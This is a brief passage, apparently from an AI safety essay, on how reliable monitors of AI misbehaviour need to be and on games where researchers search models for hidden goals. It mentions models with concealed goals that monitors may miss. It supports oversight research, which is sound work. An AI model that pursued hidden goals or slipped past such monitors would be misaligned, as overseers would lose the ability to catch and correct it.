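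Developers may not need that much certainty for every decision. A monitor that catches most misbehaviour is valuable if people can stop the model and limit the damage, but less valuable if a single failure would be catastrophic. Games in which researchers search models for hidden goals could help measure how well partial methods work, provided that some of the models have no hidden goal and the researchers must also identify those.
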